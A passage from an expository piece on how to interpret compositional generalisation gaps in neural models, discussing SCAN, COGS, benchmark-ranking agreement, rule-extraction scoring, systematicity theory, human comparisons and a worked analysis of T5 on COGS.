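| The compositional questions have longer answers or more steps | It does as badly on ID questions with answers of the same length, or its score matches the product of its accuracies on the steps |
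| The notation or the scoring rule is at fault | The gap shrinks in another notation with the same meaning |
| The questions are harder in some other way | A model that trained on the tested combinations also does badly |
| Training stopped too soon | Compositional accuracy keeps rising after ID accuracy has levelled off |
| The model can learn to combine, but slowly | The gap closes with more training examples, long before they cover every combination |
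| Chance | The gap varies widely between runs, splits or samples of questions |

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) cites evidence that accuracy on new sentence structures keeps improving long after ID accuracy has levelled off. Researchers who stop training at that point, as Kim and Linzen did with COGS, can greatly underestimate how well a Transformer would generalise.

A model that is slow to learn is hard to distinguish from one that cannot combine what it has learned at all. *Compositional-ARC* (2025) describes a study in which a model solved a composite task only after its training data was increased almost tenfold. Anyone who had measured the gap before that increase would probably have concluded that the model was incapable of the task.

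*Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) suggests looking at how fast a model's need for data grows as a task gains attributes. If each attribute has ten values, two attributes give 20 values and 100 combinations, while four give 40 values and 10,000 combinations. A systematic learner should need data roughly in proportion to the number of values, whereas one that stores combinations will need vastly more as attributes are added. Experiments on tasks of increasing size could therefore show which kind of learner a model is, which a single gap can't.

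### Other explanations for a small gap

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model is bad at both tests | The ID score is low |
| It met the combinations in pretraining | Its score falls when invented words replace the controlled ones, and falls much less on an ID test with the same invented words |
| The test uses words only in familiar positions | Accuracy falls when a word appears in a position it never had in training |
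| Training rehearsed this kind of generalisation | The model fails on other kinds of new combination |
| The test questions are too few or too alike | The model fails on close variants of questions it got right |
| A harness or repeated attempts did some of the work | The gap grows when the model has to answer alone, or at the first attempt |

The low ID score is the simplest of these to check. Of the six models that Sun and colleagues tested on SCAN's "turn left" split, Neural-BTG had the smallest gap, at 3.4 points, but it scored only 12.3% on the random split and 8.9% on "turn left". T5 had a gap of 24.6 points but got 70.3% of the "turn left" commands right.

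When the ID score is high, how much a small gap shows about systematic generalisation depends on what the split tests. Vegner and colleagues use a scale of systematicity that Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. A learner with weak systematicity can handle new combinations only if each word is in a position it occupied in training. After training on "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim", it can process "Mary loves John". Quasi-systematicity extends this to sentences with embedded clauses. Strong systematicity means handling a word in a position it never occupied in training, as the "hedgehog" sentences in COGS require.

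By this standard, the "jump twice" split of the 42-command language tests only weak systematicity, because both words appear in the same positions in the training data. A model could close the gap on this split and still fail on "jump twice" if its training data had contained "jump" only on its own. Vegner and colleagues find that many current benchmarks have the same limitation.

Training can also close one kind of generalisation gap without closing another. In their 2023 experiments on SCAN and COGS, Lake and Baroni repeatedly swapped the meanings of words during training, so the network had to infer a word's meaning from a few examples and use it in new sentences. It scored 99.98% on SCAN's random split and 99.78% on the "jump" split. On COGS it scored 99.66% on the ID test and 99.13% on the 18 lexical types, a gap of about half a point. But it got every answer wrong on SCAN's length split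 and on the three structural types in COGS. Over all 21 types, its accuracy would be 18 × 99.13 / 21 ≈ 85.0% and its gap 14.7 points. Lake and Baroni attribute these failures to a lack of productivity, the ability to handle longer and more complex expressions, which they regard as largely distinct from systematicity.

Another network in that study learned small artificial languages from a handful of examples. Some words stand for coloured discs and others for operations, such as repeating a disc three times. The best version got all ten new instructions right, and Lake and Baroni called it perfectly systematic. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) gave it 100 other instructions from the same kind of language, trying each with every assignment of words to meanings. It got 51 instructions right under every assignment, 24 under some and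 25 under none.

One failure differed from an original test item by a single word. The network had handled an instruction with the same new colour word in three places, but when a well-practised word replaced the first of these, it was right only 46% of the time. Accepting a second possible reading of the instruction raises accuracy only to 70%. Accuracy also depended on which colour was new, from 16% for yellow to 62% for green, although the choice of colour should make no difference to a learner that knows the rule.

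### Do different benchmarks agree?

If compositional benchmarks measure the same ability, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Sun and colleagues checked this with T5, BART, Neural-BTG, and a Transformer and two recurrent networks trained from scratch. They used 18 splits of SCAN, COGS, GeoQuery and Spider, four of which are ordinary ID splits. For each pair of splits, they calculated

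τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs of models

so τ is 1 when two splits rank the models identically and averages 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

The 18 splits form 153 pairs, and their average agreement was 0.22. Six models form 15 pairs, so if there are no ties, a τ of 0.22 means that two splits agree on the order of about nine pairs of models. Chance would give seven or eight. The average of 0.76 for reruns of the same split, mentioned earlier, means agreement on about 13. Sun and colleagues set the threshold for high agreement at 0.7, and only ten of the 153 pairs of splits reached it.

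Five of those ten pair an in-distribution split with a compositional split. For example, GeoQuery's standard split and Spider's template split agreed at 0.84. In such cases, an in-distribution test predicts the ranking on new combinations about as well as any second compositional test does.

Subtracting each model's compositional score from its ID score shows how much the gap depends on the benchmark.

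| Split | T5 | BART | Transformer | Neural-BTG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" | −0.1 | 98.7 | 99.9 | 12.3 |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 24.6 | 36.0 | 35.2 | 3.4 |
| SCAN, average of three MCD splits | 71.6 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 11.3 |
| COGS | 16.8 | 21.1 | 43.4 | 66.0 |
| GeoQuery, template | 1.5 | 12.1 | 25.6 | 25.5 |
| GeoQuery, TMCD | 38.4 | 41.0 | 44.4 | 42.1 |

The measured gap depends on the split: T5 has no gap on the "jump" split but a 72-point gap on SCAN's MCD splits. The difference between models also varies, with T5 and BART almost 99 points apart on "jump" but less than three points apart on GeoQuery's TMCD split.

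Sun and colleagues looked for the source of the disagreement. On average, model rankings agreed more between two datasets of human-written questions (0.54) than between two artificial datasets (0.22) or one of each (0.19). Using the same kind of split on different datasets gave slightly less agreement (0.32) than using different splits of the same dataset (0.38). For length splits alone, the average was 0.16, and the rankings on GeoQuery and SCAN were slightly negatively correlated (−0.09). "Length generalisation" therefore does not seem to be a single ability that any dataset can measure.

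Replacing words with invented ones changed the rankings again, because pretrained models lost a lot of accuracy and models without pretraining did not. On the "turn left" split, agreement between the original and altered versions was only 0.23 to 0.29.

Given these results, doing better on one benchmark supports a claim only about that benchmark. The common, broader claim that one model generalises compositionally better than another needs the same result on several datasets, preferably including human-written ones. The figure of 0.22 may not apply to current models, because T5 and BART are years old and small by today's standards, the other four models had no pretraining, and the study used no in-context learning. With only six models, a few reversals in ranking also change τ considerably.

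### Asking the model for the rules

Xu and colleagues' method needs no second test. They score the program that a model writes for the grid task described earlier, in which each of four letters controls four cells and the model is given all 16 strings. The score depends on how compactly the program describes the data and how many grids it gets right.

To compare programs, they convert each one into a table of mappings from letters to cells. A mapping from n letters to m cells has size n + m. The total size is

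L = Σ(n + m) + 20 × (number of wrong grids)

because storing one complete string and its grid takes 4 + 16 = 20 units. A program that treats every letter separately needs eight mappings from one letter to four cells, so L = 8 × 5 = 40. A program that simply lists all the answers has L = 16 × 20 = 320. The score puts these two at 100 and 0:

C = 100 × (320 − L) / 280

Anything above 320 also gets 0. If a program has the ideal table but gets two grids wrong, L is 80 and C is 85.7. If it gets every grid right but treats the first two letters as a unit, it needs four mappings of size 10 and four of size 5. L is then 60 and C is 92.9.

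The next table shows average scores over 30 rules for each layout. The last column comes from an ordinary compositional test, in which DeepSeek-V3.2 saw eight of the strings and had to produce the grid for a new one. Both DeepSeek columns are for the version that reasons before answering.

| Cells each letter controls | o3-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.2, rule score | DeepSeek-V3.2, accuracy on new strings |
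|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A row | 95.7 | 92.9 | 84.7 | 0.0 | 64.5 | 100% |
| A 2 × 2 block | 57.1 | 43.0 | 47.6 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 86.7% |
| A column | 27.3 | 30.4 | 14.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53.3% |
| Four random cells | 0.7 | 10.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 30.0% |

The logic is the same in every version of the task, and the examples always contain enough information to find the rule. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models do best with rows because the cells of a row are next to each other in the text. Scores also fell when the letters no longer controlled the rows in order (the first letter the first row, and so on), from 95.7 to 73.2 for o3-mini and from 89.8 to 26.5 for DeepSeek-R1. These models are no longer the strongest available, so the contrast between layouts is more informative than the scores.

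The programs also show how a model failed, which an accuracy score does not. When the cells were random, o3-mini got almost every grid right, but its average table size was 318, so its programs were nearly always phrase tables that listed the answers. Qwen-Max wrote short programs, with an average table size of 62, and got about 15 of the 16 grids wrong because it used a simple rule that did not fit.

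Without the split, there are no held-out combinations that a model might already have seen, but the task then tests whether a model can find and state a structure, not whether it can generalise. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 86.7% of new strings right in the block layout but had a rule score of 1.9, and Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two measures. Poor programming doesn't explain the low rule scores, because models that received the rule in words wrote correct programs at least 98% of the time. Perhaps the models can use a pattern without being able to state it, much as people can speak grammatically without being able to write a grammar.

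A high rule score is good evidence that a model has recognised the parts and how they combine, but a low score is weak evidence that it will fail on new combinations. The method is also hard to extend. Xu and colleagues use hand-made rules to convert programs into tables, which may not cover other tasks, and they cannot yet score rules written in ordinary language.

### Behaviour or mechanism

Researchers also disagree about whether systematicity is a property of a model's behaviour or of how the model works. *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (2025) treats the drop in accuracy from a base set of sentences to new sentences made from the same parts as a direct measure of systematicity. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to explain why minds are systematic, so for them such a drop could only be indirect evidence of how a model works.

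The case for using behaviour as evidence goes back to an example by the philosopher Gareth Evans, which *From Frege to chatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) retells. A language with ten names and ten predicates has 100 sentences. One speaker might know the 20 words and a rule for joining them, while another has learned the meaning of each sentence separately, and both would understand every sentence. Evans proposed introducing a new name in one sentence and checking whether the speaker also understands it with the other predicates. Only the speaker who knows the rule should manage this. The test is a small compositional split that distinguishes the two speakers by their behaviour alone.

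Examining a model's internal structure might not show whether it generalises systematically. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an argument by the philosopher Aizawa that a machine can compute with compositional symbols and still not be systematic. Russin and colleagues attribute a similar point to Hadley (1997), that a programmer can write a symbolic system that handles some combinations but not others. David Chalmers objected that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, if it worked, would also rule out symbolic systems built from neural networks, which they accepted were possible. If no type of internal structure guarantees systematic behaviour, it seems better to measure the behaviour itself.

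Goodale and Mascarenhas give the best opposing argument. In their example, a language has exactly four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb, and every speaker understands all four. The speakers could have memorised a list of the four sentences, but they could just as easily have memorised three, so memorisation does not explain why nobody understands only three. If speakers instead know two names and a relation and can combine them, they will understand all four. A perfect score shows that a system handles every sentence but not why it does, so it gives little reason to expect the same from the next system or on the next test.

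Vegner and colleagues describe a Transformer that learned to predict routes from Manhattan taxi journeys. It was excellent at predicting the next turn, but its implied map included roads that don't exist, and it produced far fewer valid routes when researchers forced it to take detours. They also describe the opposite case, in which researchers could read a task's hidden variables from a Transformer's internal activity, yet the model failed on new combinations because it did not use those variables. It succeeded when researchers added a network that took them as input. A model can therefore show a large gap even when it contains the information it needs.

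Internal evidence has its own ambiguities, since Khandelwal and Pavlick found correct answers both with and without a detectable intermediate step.

Goodale and Mascarenhas found the network's failures using only behavioural tests, which suggests that wider testing can catch much of what a small benchmark misses. But knowing how the network had been trained helped them choose those tests. Its training rules produced between two and eight discs, so they tried rules that repeat a disc once or nine times, and it could learn neither. Nobody can choose tests this way for a commercial language model whose training data is unpublished. A small gap in such a model supports a claim only about new combinations like those tested. Claims about other kinds of combination need either much broader tests or evidence about the mechanism.

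### The human gap

People lose accuracy on new combinations too. In Lake and Baroni's 2023 experiment, 25 people learned an artificial language from 14 examples, which stayed on the screen, and then responded to ten new instructions. They got 80.7% exactly right, and 72.5% when the answer was longer than any in the examples. The experiment had no separate ID test, but if they had scored 100% on familiar instructions, their gap would have been about 19 points overall and 27.5 points on longer answers.

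Even these scores may overstate how well people generalise. Lake and Baroni excluded five of the original 30 participants for missing attention checks, then dropped 13% of the remaining data because participants had failed to reproduce the examples. The second exclusion is reasonable for this purpose, since it resembles requiring a high in-distribution score.

In 24.4% of the errors, people gave one disc for each word, as if the words for operations were names of colours, so not all the errors were slips. Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that someone may fail to respond to a sentence for reasons unrelated to their grasp of the language, such as a bad experience with a person it mentions. We should allow for such reasons in models too, but they cannot explain why a network gets the same instruction wrong under every assignment of words. Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on their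 new instructions, so the human score on those is unknown.

*LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (2024) found a larger gap in people than in GPT-4 and Claude 3 when it compared analogy problems that depend on one attribute with problems that combine two. People's agreement with the reference answers fell from about 0.7 to 0.4 in one comparison and from about 0.6 to 0.5 in another, though the second drop was not statistically significant. Neither model showed a significant drop. The study notes other possible explanations for this result, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that having no gap makes a model human-like. In a pilot study with 14 people, *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) found that participants did better than chance at extending rules to new sequences, but did not beat a recurrent network on one artificial language or a Transformer on another.

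People and models are hard to test in the same way. In *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (2026), people worked from detailed written instructions under time pressure, while the models received a fully worked example. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) matched the tasks more closely. People saw active sentences with an invented verb, "blorked", and dragged nouns into the blanks around it. The researchers fine-tuned models such as BERT to fill the same blanks, then tested whether people and models could extend the verb to passive sentences.

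The standard for judging a gap depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that a model has learned a rule and applies it reliably, the gap should be close to zero, because a rule for "twice" works equally well with any verb. To test whether the model generalises as people do, researchers should compare it with people on the same questions. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) observes that imitating human behaviour often diverges from being as systematic as possible, so a model with no gap could still fail to generalise as people do.

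### A worked judgement: T5 on COGS

Sun and colleagues' T5 scored 99.7% on the COGS ID test and 82.9% on the generalisation set, an absolute gap of 16.8 points and a relative gap of 17%. The ID score is high enough to make the comparison meaningful. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because the generalisation set has 21,000 sentences and the results of the three training runs hardly differed.

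Kim and colleagues' T5-Base, which had almost the same overall score as Sun and colleagues' model, got 96.3% on the 18 lexical types of sentence and about 5% on the 3 structural types. Lexical errors therefore lowered its overall score by 18 × 3.7 / 21 ≈ 3.2 points, and structural errors lowered it by 3 × 94.7 / 21 ≈ 13.5 points. If Sun and colleagues' model made similar errors, about four fifths of its lost accuracy comes from the three structural types. Its gap of 16.8 points would then be an average of near-success on the lexical types and near-total failure on the structural ones, and would not describe a mostly systematic model.

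T5's structural failures could have causes other than an inability to combine phrases in new ways. The two nesting types also involve long answers and variable numbers not seen in training. The third type, which some researchers consider unfair, became much easier for small Transformers when their training data contained more kinds of noun phrase. To rule out these explanations, researchers would have to test T5 with more varied training data, another notation and in-distribution sentences of matching length.

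The lexical success is just as hard to attribute to the COGS training set, because T5's pretraining data almost certainly contained the tested words in their new roles. The result also doesn't carry over to other benchmarks, since T5's gap is zero on one split of SCAN and 72 points on another.

T5 fine-tuned on COGS translates familiar English words in new roles almost as accurately as familiar combinations, but with this notation and training set it nearly always fails when the sentence structure is new. This is the strongest claim that the gap and its breakdown by type support.
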